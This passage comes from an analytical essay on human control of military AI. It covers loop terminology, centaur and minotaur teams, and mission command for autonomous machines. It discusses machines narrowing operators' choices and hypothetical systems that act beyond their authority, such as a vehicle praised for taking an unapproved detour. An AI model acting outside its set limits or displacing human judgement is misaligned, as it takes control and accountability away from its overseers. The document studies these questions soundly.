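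Some European data protection rights apply only to solely automated decisions, which gives an organisation a reason to say that a person took part. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a proposed European directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role.

They also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and the gains in tasks that involved creating something. When the AI alone was better than the human alone, adding the human made the result worse. If this held for weapons, an operator who checked the output of a very accurate target classifier might make the final decisions less accurate. But the review did not test weapons, and accuracy is only one reason to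 keep a person involved. A commander may accept some loss of accuracy to have someone who can refuse an unlawful order.

Armed forces could plausibly be accused of humanwashing, but Wilson and colleagues take their evidence of it from civilian settings and do not measure how common it is. They advise asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect. Some weapons would pass this test, including the Patriot, which will not fire without an operator's confirmation.

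### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

DiNapoli's third objection is that loop terms draw attention to how a system is used and away from how it is designed. His main example is the collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, which killed ten sailors and injured 48.

The ship's new touch-screen navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in a manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and let other stations on the ship take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. Steering passed by accident from the helm to a second station, the lee helm. Crootof and colleagues explain that the screens showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The crew believed they could not steer, and while they tried to regain control, the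 ship turned into the tanker's path.

The Navy's investigation blamed the crew for complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and the chief petty officer responsible for training on the system with dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made the operators' errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system has faced any known consequences. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version to its destroyers, though it later decided to replace the touch screens with a physical wheel and throttle.

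DiNapoli connects the case with what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what the machine did. For example, Crootof and colleagues report sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot software switched itself off less than a second before a crash. The driver was formally in control at the moment of impact but had no time to act.

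A speaker in remarks published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls this accountability "in the thin sense". There is somebody to blame, but nobody first made sure that the person was prepared.

The *McCain* collision shows that bad design can cause an operator's mistake and that the operator may be punished for it anyway, but it is much weaker evidence against the word "loop". DiNapoli called the sailors humans in the loop, but the word "loop" does not appear in the Navy's findings as he quotes them. Navies also held captains responsible for collisions long before ships had computers. The old engineering sense of the phrase describes the accident fairly well. When steering passed to the lee helm, the helmsman dropped out of the control loop without knowing it, and his controls no longer affected the ship.

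Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo's observation that judges tend to hold the person "in the loop" liable for what a robotic system does. This is better evidence of a link between wording and blame, but it doesn't settle whether judges are following the phrase or simply holding the nearest human responsible.

One way to account for designers is to include them in the loop. James Baker, in *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020), holds that a human is always in the loop with AI, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. But every weapon then has a human in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes one weapon from another. A narrower definition leaves out the designers again. The third objection is therefore sound as a warning that loop terms are not enough on their own. A rule could use them for the moment of attack and set separate requirements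 for design, testing and training.

### Defining the human by the machine

Chapa considers the fourth objection more fundamental than the ambiguity of the AMRAAM. He argues that saying a human is in the machine's loop suggests that the machine already has a task and that someone must now find a place for the person. He would define the human's task first and then ask where a machine could help. DiNapoli agrees, and adds that in war AI must remain a tool and never take the role of the person using it.

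The history of "human in the loop" gives them some support, since Pedelty used the phrase for a person doing work that engineers had not yet automated. But many officers now connect it with the OODA loop and may well take it to mean a person's own decision cycle. DiNapoli also quotes campaigners and a Red Cross official who insist that people must not delegate the decision to kill. Human Rights Watch argued the same in 2012, using loop terms throughout, so the vocabulary did not stop it from asking whether machines should kill at all.

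Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed replacing "human in the loop" with "computers in the loop", which puts people at the centre. Wilson and colleagues reply that this keeps the misleading loop and still reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to a single dimension. The objection that "human in the loop" puts the machine at the centre is the weakest of DiNapoli's four, because neither he nor Chapa offers evidence that people who use the phrase go on to give machines more authority. Chapa's practical advice doesn't depend on this objection, since a planner can start from the human's task whatever words the manual uses.

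### Software that narrows the choice

DiNapoli expects the boundary problem to get worse with agentic AI, which pursues a goal through several steps and adapts its approach as it goes. The loop is easy to identify when a wingman only flies from one point to another, but when the same software navigates, watches for threats and changes its plan, it is much less clear which decision the human is supposed to be part of.

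Annett and Giordano describe a different effect. As software becomes more autonomous, it ranks, filters and arranges information before a person sees it. The operator still has the authority to decide, but has less time and chooses among options the machine has selected. The operator also questions the machine less as it proves fast and consistent. An outside observer would see the same person at the same console, and might not notice that their judgement had less and less influence on the result.

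In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano divide this process into five levels and say what each requires from people:

| Level | What the AI does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
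| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and conduct enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and lines of accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex surroundings | Validate it before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

Annett and Giordano propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks. The software would have to produce transparent outputs and auditable logs, and "human-in-the-loop checkpoints" would be compulsory at defined thresholds of escalation. The model keeps the loop terms that DiNapoli wants to abolish, and its levels resemble those that the Defense Science Board advised against. Annett and Giordano want to restore the loop, and their argument supports DiNapoli's diagnosis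 more than his remedy.

The essays are short and present no experiments, although Annett and Giordano call the effects on operators measurable. They also say that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in every operational engagement, but the text Chapa quotes is weaker. It provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, and requires that their design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". A compulsory checkpoint would therefore be a new rule in many cases, and Annett and Giordano would have to argue for it.

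They do not say where the thresholds should be, or how a checkpoint would undo the narrowing that came before it. Suppose software reduces two hundred possible targets to three, and an officer stops to consider them carefully. The officer can reject all three, but needs some way of looking at the other 197 to tell whether the software was right to discard them.

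## Centaurs and minotaurs: who directs whom in a mixed team

If software picks three targets from two hundred and an officer chooses among the three, the officer is in the loop by any common definition. Loop terms describe what happens if the officer does nothing, but not how the software shaped the choice. Two figures from Greek myth describe that relation more directly. In military writing, a centaur, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body, is a team in which a human directs machines. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, so the term refers to a team in which a machine directs people.

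### From chess to combat

The military borrowed the term "centaur" from chess. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM computer. A year later he introduced "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play on the same side. The human uses the program to evaluate moves and try out sequences of them, then decides what to play. These pairs became known as centaurs.

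Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09 and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he advised armed forces to learn from advanced chess. He called machine intelligence "brittle" because it can beat people at narrow tasks but often fails badly in conditions its programmers didn't plan for, whereas people adapt. He allowed for one exception, a major advance in methods such as neural networks. Neural networks have since advanced a great deal, and today's language models are built on them.

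In a November 2015 speech, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work presented human-machine teaming as a core part of the Pentagon's "third offset strategy", a plan to gain an edge over rivals through new technology. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a press note on the speech, Scharre (2015) also called such teaming "centaur warfighting". He wrote that hybrid teams were the best at chess and "will be the best in combat as well".

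### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

The full argument came less than four months later. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, was mainly concerned with accidents. Machines are fast, precise and reliable but cope badly with surprises, and people are flexible but make mistakes. Scharre thought that choosing between them was a false choice, because a team could have the strengths of both. To show how, he separated three roles that a person can play in an attack:

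- As *essential operator*, the person does work without which the weapon cannot hit its target.
- As *moral agent*, the person judges whether force is appropriate, for example whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians.
- As *fail-safe*, the person can change or stop the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

His main illustration is an American attack on a mobile radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. The weapons officer of an F-15E fighter steered a missile remotely, using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. The crew had played all three roles, since they guided the weapon, judged that the target did not justify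 destroying a church, and aborted the attack.

A person can also fill some of these roles without the others. A GPS-guided bomb steers itself, so it needs no operator after release, but a crew that can watch the target and call the bomb off can still act as moral agent and fail-safe. Scharre expected machines to take over the operator's role in many weapons and often to do it better, but he thought the other two roles would be far harder to automate. In his centaur, therefore, a machine finds, tracks and aims, and a person authorises each target, as in C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Where an enemy jams long-range radio, he would send uninhabited vehicles ahead and put their human controllers in vehicles close behind, within range of links that are harder to jam.

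The best evidence for the human's role as a fail-safe comes from Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft despite having humans in the loop. Scharre accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed. But the crews then halted the system, and he argues that a battery without a crew could have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. He compares the human to the circuit breakers that stop trading when share prices fall too quickly. This role demands much less than preventing the first mistake, because the crew only has to notice that something has gone wrong and stop the weapon. Scharre still insists that armed forces must train operators to use their judgement, or the human will be in the loop "in name only".

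### When chess engines no longer needed help

Scharre recognized a limit to the chess analogy in 2016, noting that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected this time threshold to rise as computers improved, until humans could not help however long they had. This had happened by 2023, when Scharre said in a podcast debate, the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), that engines were so good that the human "just gets in the way". He reported that Kasparov had moved to a different image, the shepherd, who picks the right AI system for each job and doesn't try to improve its moves.

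Chess now counts against the prediction that Scharre drew from it in 2015, but it counts less strongly against his three roles for humans as operators, moral agents and fail-safes. The human in a chess centaur contributed better moves, which is closest to the operator's job. Players don't have to decide whether a capture is morally right, and the rules don't change during the game, so chess never tested whether people are useful as moral agents and is a poor test of them as fail-safes.

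The loss of the human-machine team's advantage in chess still matters, because the argument that choosing between humans and machines is a false choice assumed that a team would fight better than a machine alone. If the machine does better without help, a commander who keeps a human as moral agent may have to give up some speed or accuracy. The commander then faces a real choice and can defend keeping the human, but can't cite chess as support.

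### Sparrow and Henschke's reply

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke accept that people and machines will fight in teams, but dispute that the people will be in charge.

Early AI researchers expected chess and calculation to be the hard problems, but walking through a cluttered room or picking up a cup proved harder to automate. Sparrow and Henschke start their argument from this history. They believe that AI is still advancing much faster than robotics, so it is often easier to replace the person who decides than the person who lifts and carries.

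They also find software directing people in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to send and tells workers through handheld devices what to collect. It also decides where to store goods to save collection time, so workers could not find them without it. Many lorry drivers follow routes that software chooses, while sensors report on their driving and the system may penalise them automatically.

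Sparrow and Henschke think military planners have overlooked the case for machines directing humans because the successful uncrewed systems have been aircraft, which meet few obstacles in the sky. On land, soldiers have to haul guns through mud, build defences and clear buildings. At sea, crews have to load weapons and repair engines. Machines do these jobs badly, but they can already combine drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals to identify and rank targets. Scharre doubted that machines could make the judgements that the law of war requires. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the setting often makes the judgement easy. In some areas every tank or submarine may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can tell a tank from a civilian vehicle.

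The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and in 2022 it asked industry about adding an "AI-enabled digital battlefield assistant". Although "assistant" suggests a subordinate, Sparrow and Henschke conclude that the machine's advice will acquire the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". People tend to trust a reliable machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. This assistant would also draw on sensors that the soldier cannot see, and a soldier who ignored it might endanger the squad.

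Sparrow and Henschke also argue that competition could give every armed force a reason to adopt minotaurs. As AI speeds up battle, people have less time to decide, so a centaur force that leaves decisions to them may lose to a minotaur force that doesn't. In the long run, Sparrow and Henschke can imagine an AI in the role of a general, if simulations become accurate enough to train it.

### Whether a machine may order people into battle

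Sparrow and Henschke think there are strong moral reasons to accept minotaurs. If machine direction prevents friendly fire and reduces the risk to troops, commanders may owe it to their troops to use it. A country fighting a just war also has a duty to fight effectively.

They consider the objection that an AI would use soldiers as cannon fodder. If this means that the AI would waste lives through incompetence, evidence of lower casualties could answer it. A deeper objection draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as means. It is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers the respect this requires. Another objection draws on republican political thought, which holds that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine's power seems arbitrary because a machine cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons.

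Sparrow and Henschke find merit in both objections but note that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes and don't always justify their orders to them. A strong intuition remains that a machine should not have the authority to send a human to his death, as does the problem of whom bereaved parents should blame. They expect the law to place the blame on a human further up the chain of command.

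In a podcast about his article with Henschke, Sparrow draws a better distinction between human and machine commanders. A machine can give a reason for an order, but it has nothing at stake and does not stand behind its words as an officer does. Sparrow and Henschke also argue that anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to send friendly troops into danger will find it hard to explain why an autonomous weapon may choose which enemies to kill.

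### Scharre's answer

Scharre accepted most of the technical argument when he debated Sparrow on the US Army War College podcast in June 2023. He agreed that robots struggle with physical work, said recent progress in AI had surprised him, and added supporting examples from computer games. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, the human and the AI command the same units, so any advantage comes from processing information and making decisions, which armed forces call command and control. The developers had to slow their systems down because the AI was almost unbeatable in small-unit tactics at full speed.

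Scharre disagreed about the implications. He took the minotaur as a warning about an outcome that "presumably" nobody wants, and he stressed that societies choose how to use a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. He argued that some tasks should stay with people even if machines can do them, and that decisions about force are the essence of the military profession. He also doubted that armed forces would hurry to adopt AI. It received only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget at the time, and the officers he had met were often reluctant to give up their own tasks.

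Sparrow replied that an enemy who went "all in" on AI command and won battles with it would leave little room for moral concerns, and that human generals who no longer directed wars would lose the skill to take over again. Scharre acknowledged the pressure to match such an enemy, since a country that loses a war may cease to exist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called human control over warfare essential and asked how anyone could end a war that ran at superhuman speed.

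The disagreement is therefore less about machines than about how much choice competition leaves armed forces. Scharre's answer works only if they can refuse minotaurs without putting themselves at a serious disadvantage, or if rivals agree to refuse them together. Sparrow and Henschke raise the possibility of an international ban but doubt that it is feasible.

### Which premises are questions of fact

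Most of the minotaur argument consists of empirical claims, some more secure than others. The claim about machine cognition is strongest for limited tasks such as recognising tanks or allocating guns to targets. It is weaker for directing a campaign, because war, unlike a game, has no complete set of rules. CNAS (2026) lists faults that matter in command: language models invent facts, may give analysts information that confirms their existing views, and can be deceived by an enemy who plants false data. These faults don't prove that people would do better, since enemies deceive human staffs too, but they do mean that success in games is not enough to establish the claim.

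The claim about robots may be the first to become outdated. If robots could haul guns and clear buildings, minotaur teams would no longer need humans for physical work. The force would then probably have few people in it, rather than return to centaurs. Sparrow and Henschke partly recognize this. They propose investing in better robots to avoid minotaurs, but warn that the same software might make AI better at command.

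Faster decisions help in some situations more than others. If a crew needs several minutes to move and load a gun, choosing its target ten seconds sooner gains little. Scharre made a similar point in 2016 about weapons that target people. Attackers on foot move so slowly that the defender loses almost nothing by waiting for a human to authorise fire. Speed matters more when software coordinates dozens of guns, or when a missile is seconds away. The argument from tempo is strong for air defence and the allocation of fire, but much weaker for an infantry squad, where Sparrow and Henschke expect the battlefield assistant to be used.

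Sparrow and Henschke rely on a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick for their claim about automation bias. There is good evidence that people often defer to machines, but how far soldiers would defer after the training Scharre recommends is a separate question.

### When advice becomes an order

Good advice is not an order, even when someone always follows it. Drivers who follow a navigation system at every junction are not under its command, because they chose the destination and can ignore the system without doing anything wrong.

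Sparrow and Henschke's phrase combines three ways in which advice can work like an order. Advice has psychological force if soldiers stop questioning it. It has normative force if soldiers may question it but would be wrong to reject it, because the machine has more information and other people's lives depend on the soldiers. It has institutional force only if the army punishes soldiers who reject it.

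The psychological kind is enough to give the machine control over the result. If nobody ever overrides the software, it determines who dies, regardless of what is written in the manual. But only the institutional kind is command in the ordinary sense, and a machine cannot create it alone. A person has to write the rule or impose the punishment, and that person then shares responsibility for the results of the machine's advice.

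An army may informally punish officers who override its software. If one officer overrides it, turns out to be wrong and loses a promotion, while a colleague who followed equally bad advice is forgiven because the software recommended it, others will learn to obey the software. An army can find out whether its software only advises officers or in effect directs them by comparing how it treats these two mistakes.

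Sparrow and Henschke go too far when they suspect that C-RAM and Phalanx are already minotaurs because their operators are unlikely to contradict them. In these weapons the machine aims and fires the gun, so the operator does none of the physical work that defined the minotaur. Operators who rarely refuse aren't necessarily deferring to the machine. An operator who approves firing at a hundred real rockets has had no reason to refuse, and might still refuse when the target is a friendly aircraft.

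They also describe a supposedly autonomous weapon as the head of a minotaur whose body is the crew that loads and repairs it. Almost any complex weapon would fit that definition, because they all need maintenance. The term is more useful when a machine sets tasks for people, such as when software assigns targets to a gun crew.

### Centaurs above, minotaurs below

Some American officers and scholars propose using centaurs at some levels of war and minotaurs at others. The strategic level concerns the aims of a war and the forces committed to it, the operational level concerns campaigns, and the tactical level concerns individual fights. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College helped write two articles for the Modern War Institute that take this approach but differ below the strategic level.

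| Level | "Strategic centaur" article | "Neocentaur" article |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Humans must direct | Humans must direct |
| Operational | Machine direction may be appropriate | The greatest danger; machine direction only by a deliberate decision |
| Tactical | Machine direction may be appropriate | AI should support small-unit leaders; machine direction only by a deliberate decision |

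In the earlier article, written for the Modern War Institute, Barry, Wilcox and Chase Metcalf expect the need for speed to push armies towards minotaurs in the field. They would resist this at the strategic level, because an AI general would face moral questions that data cannot settle. They still use chess as evidence that teams outperform either partner alone, although Scharre had said in 2023 that this was no longer true of chess. Their case for strategic centaurs rests on moral judgement, so it doesn't need the chess example.

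In the later article for the Modern War Institute, Barry and Wilcox worry more about the levels below. By "minotaur drift" they mean the gradual surrender of authority to machines that people were supposed to oversee. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza. The earlier article describes reviewers who spent an average of twenty seconds on each target and often checked only that the target was a man. Barry and Wilcox see the greatest risk in divisional and corps headquarters, where a tired staff finds it easier to edit a machine's plan than to write its own.

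Barry and Wilcox propose matching the tool to the staff section. They would give planners software that calculates reliably, for example how much time and fuel a brigade needs to reach its objective. They would keep some planning teams away from purely generative AI, which they think suppresses original ideas. They prefer "deterministic" systems, which always give the same answer to the same input. This makes the answers easier to check, but a deterministic system can repeat the same mistake every time, and its consistency may encourage people to defer to it. Barry and Wilcox report that they have tested the neocentaur in classrooms and wargames, but they publish no results showing whether it prevents drift.

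The division by levels has a deeper problem. Both articles say that in fast, connected wars the actions of a small unit can have strategic effects. If so, a machine that directs a squad may settle a strategic question before any centaur team at the strategic level has considered it. Lavender is an example because, according to the articles, decisions about individual targets made it harder to end the war and build a peace.

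In *The Centaur's Dilemma*, James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, asks how to gain the speed and capacity of AI while keeping enough human control for law and accountability. Each human check gives up some of the speed that made the machine attractive. Scharre saw the centaur as a way to avoid choosing between humans and machines, but Baker uses it to name this dilemma. He treats the dilemma as a task for lawyers and the people who organise government decisions, since no team design will remove it.

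### More than one head

The two images improve on loop terms in one important respect by showing who directs whom. In the earlier example, a gun crew fires at targets chosen by software. The gun does not fire unless the crew acts, so there is a human in the loop of selecting and attacking. Baker would find a human in the loop even without the crew, because people wrote the software. Both statements are compatible with a machine choosing every target, whereas the term "minotaur" makes clear that the machine directs the crew.

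The centaur and minotaur images are misleading because each creature has one head, while a military team usually has several people and several machines making decisions. An officer may set the priorities, software may rank the targets, and a sergeant may decide that the road to the firing position is too dangerous. Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast is overdrawn and that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws the team's boundary. For example, a squad led by an AI is a minotaur when considered alone, but part of a centaur if a human officer commands that AI.

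In a minotaur team, where the machine directs the humans, soldiers told to clear a building still decide when to enter, whom to shoot and whether to accept a surrender. Annett and Giordano warn that in a centaur team, where the human directs, the machine may choose what the human sees. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), an article by a US Navy officer, uses the phrase "moral enmeshment", which suggests that human and machine are less cleanly divided than the centaur image implies.

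Control of a human-machine team can pass between the human and the machine within seconds, whereas a centaur or minotaur always has the same head directing it. The pilot directs an F-16 until the ground-collision system pulls it up, and then the pilot takes over again. Anyone who calls such a team a centaur or a minotaur therefore has to say which decision and which moment they mean.

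## Machines as teammates, subordinates or tools

Military writers call the machine in a human-machine team a teammate, a subordinate or a tool, and their choice affects whom they hold responsible when the machine does harm. Which term fits depends on more than whether a human or a machine directs the team.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed "loyal wingman" for crewed fighters, can be seen as a teammate, a subordinate or a tool. The word "collaborative" suggests a teammate. When Frank Kendall compared the fighter pilot to someone calling plays, he made the aircraft sound more like a subordinate that carries out instructions. The Air Force also buys and tests it as equipment, as it would a tool.

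Suppose a pilot sends an uncrewed wingman ahead to jam an enemy radar so that bombers can get past. The radio link fails, and the wingman's sensors then detect an aircraft heading for the pilot at high speed. The wingman stops jamming, turns back and shoots down the aircraft, which turns out to be an airliner. A court martial could ask a human wingman what he saw, how he understood his orders and why he left his task, but nobody can usefully ask an uncrewed aircraft, so somebody has to decide which people should answer these questions.

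### The military case for teammates

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide for the American and British armed forces, defines teaming as a process in which feedback between a person and a machine changes the behaviour of both. For example, an operator sends a drone into defended airspace under rules that limit what it may do. The drone classifies targets by itself, and its classifications affect what the operator does next. The guide contrasts this with artillery, because a gunner can predict what a gun will do and it produces no information the gunner has to take into account.

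Their case for teaming starts from the rivalry with China, which they think may match Western countries in AI. If both sides have similar technology, the advantage goes to the force that combines it best with its people. Like Scharre, they would give people and machines the tasks that each does better. They want commanders to find the bottlenecks in their operations, give machines as much of that work as possible, and move people to tasks at the limits of what machines can handle. Staffs could then shrink, and robots could do jobs too dangerous for people, such as attacking in heavily defended airspace.

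Kaushal and colleagues add that armed forces may not shrink overall, since machines need people to repair and supply them. An enemy would also have more reason to attack the few remaining human operators, even in their barracks. This gives the Air Force a practical reason to build a wingman that breaks off to protect its pilot, because the pilot would be the hardest member of the formation to replace.

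The guide draws on three expert workshops, existing literature and consultations, so its evidence is mostly informed opinion about what such teams could achieve. Its definition is also too broad, because it would cover a radar and its operator. If the radar detects an aircraft and the operator then points it somewhere else, each has changed what the other does, but hardly anyone would call the radar a teammate.

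### What teamwork requires

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think a team needs, besides feedback, a shared goal and members who can predict one another's actions. The members also need what psychologists call a shared mental model, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common understanding of the mission, tasks, roles and intended outcome. A human wingman who sees the pilot turn sharply can often guess why, and knows what the pilot expects in response.

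In 2007 Groom and Nass challenged the assumption that robots could meet the requirements for being teammates. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may distrust them and not accept them on their teams. Ben Shneiderman, who proposed "computers in the loop", also rejects the teammate metaphor. He argues that computers cannot take responsibility, and that designers who imitate human colleagues may neglect the things machines do better than people.

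The point about mental models could become outdated as software improves, but there is little evidence that it has. Hepworth and colleagues, who favour treating robots as partners, report that researchers measure only the human side of shared understanding, mostly with questionnaires. Nobody has yet defined what it would mean for the machine to share that understanding. A sense of self matters less for the wingman, because the pilot mainly needs to know what the aircraft will do, and a machine could be predictable without having a self.

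Predictability is hard to achieve because armed forces want autonomous machines partly to respond to events nobody foresaw. The teammate metaphor may also lead people to make wrong predictions about what a machine will do. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon's sergeant because a quirk in its software makes it follow the beacon it has the most data about. The soldiers conclude that the sergeant is its favourite human and treat the vehicle like a military dog. If they believed it was loyal, they might expect it, without good reason, to stay with the sergeant under fire.

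The phrase "loyal wingman" can lead to the same mistake. A loyal colleague protects the pilot out of concern, whereas the aircraft does so only if its software gives the pilot's survival more weight than its jamming task. That same weighting may make the aircraft fire on an airliner.

### Command by intent

Commanders have long had subordinates whom they couldn't direct minute by minute. About 150 years ago the Prussian army developed a way of commanding them called *Auftragstaktik*, which Western forces now call mission command. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and the limits on what subordinates may do, and leaves the means to them. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, shortens this to "what not how". For example, a commander might order a subordinate to keep a radar jammed until the bombers have passed, without crossing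 a certain border, rather than to fly a particular route at a particular height.

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control of machines with "meaningful human command". They define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and object that it wastes the machine's autonomy, gives up its speed and requires a continuous radio link that an enemy can jam. Under meaningful human command, the commander would set the intent and the limits, and the machine would act freely within them.

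Their objection works only against definitions of control that require someone to watch the machine. There is no agreed definition, and DiNapoli's does not require constant watching, so a commander who sets good limits in advance might satisfy it.

They illustrate their proposal with a fictional robotic vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one and tells it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time and is within its authority. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander finds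 out partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues compare this to the disciplined initiative a commander would expect of a human subordinate, which means acting independently within the commander's intent. But the detour puts few people at risk besides the patient, who needs the vehicle to keep moving. When its link failed, the wingman in the airliner example likewise interpreted its instructions broadly to serve what its software treated as the larger purpose. Approving the detour also gave the commander very little control, since the vehicle had already set off.

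Bunker (2020) had earlier been more doubtful about which principles of mission command apply to machines. The table compares his answers with the revised ones.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as confidence in how the machine functions |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
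| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The four changes rest largely on the story of the vehicle, which interprets its orders correctly because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the story that way. It usefully describes what a machine would have to do, but it is not evidence that a machine can do it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper from INSS, a research institute of the American National Defense University, states that such systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent".

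### Deciding in advance

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) had already used the phrase for a more cautious arrangement, modelled on the medical advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. In her proposal, a commander would sign an "advance control directive" that authorises what a machine may do while people cannot usefully intervene, for example because events move too fast, as in defence against a cyberattack, or so slowly that people stop paying attention, as on a long undersea patrol.

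The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would run possible missions in simulation, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones until people could follow each decision and think about it. The directive would then record:

- what the machine can do, where it is vulnerable, and the terrain and weather it can cope with;
- the missions and actions that the commander authorises, with the legal obligations that apply;
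- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions, including those the manufacturer designed;
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records that investigators will need.

Devitt argues that commanders can be morally responsible for the result only if they decided freely, knew the relevant facts and were capable of making the decision. If the wingman's developers had not told the commander how often it confused airliners with fighters, signing the directive would not make him responsible for that error.

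The medical precedent is discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but a good deal of research has found no link between them and the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. War is probably even harder to plan for, because the enemy tries to create situations that nobody anticipated. The analogy is also weak on consent. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, but the people a weapon may kill have not agreed to anything.

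Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to a set of authorised actions and will not depart from it. Her proposal is nearly the opposite of what Hepworth and colleagues propose under the same name. A machine under Devitt's directive would not take an unauthorised detour, while the fictional vehicle is praised for taking one. Her version makes it easier to say who authorised an action, but it loses much of the flexibility that makes mission command valuable. She expects orders to machines to spell out many more options than orders to people. Yet she also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

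### Writing intent into software

Annett and Giordano go further by proposing to build the commander's intent into the software. The first version of their model, Synthesized Command and Control, relied partly on compulsory human checkpoints. A week later, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argued against relying on these checkpoints. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

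They describe the alternative with a formula borrowed from signal analysis. A(f) represents the machine's behaviour, divided by how quickly each part changes. The low frequencies contain lasting matters, such as the mission's aim and policy limits, and the high frequencies contain quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), expresses the commander's priorities and the risk he accepts. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), what the machine actually does.

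If "applying" means multiplying, as in an audio equaliser, then S(f) = W(f) × A(f). If the commander set W at 1 for low frequencies and 0.2 for high ones, the wingman would keep its long-term aims at full strength but only a fifth of its tendency to react to sudden events. It would therefore be more likely to carry on jamming when the unknown aircraft appeared.

But the same setting would also weaken a sudden decision to call off an attack. The American crew who steered their missile away from a Serbian church with three seconds left were reacting to a local event. Annett and Giordano say the weighting would vary with the context, which could in principle preserve this kind of reaction and suppress the other. Somebody would still have to specify the context for the software, and the formula does not help with that. They report no tests of the model. Their diagram also labels S(f) as the supervisory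 constraints, although the text defines it as the resulting behaviour.

The proposal does recognise that a commander can lose control long before the moment of attack, and Annett and Giordano accept that this widens the commander's responsibility. Command would include choosing the constraints and checking that they work, so a commander would answer for the system's design as well as for individual decisions. They nevertheless end by calling AI "a true operational partner" and more than "a mere tool", although a partner would normally have a say in the mission's aims and their software has none.

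### Understanding, refusal and punishment

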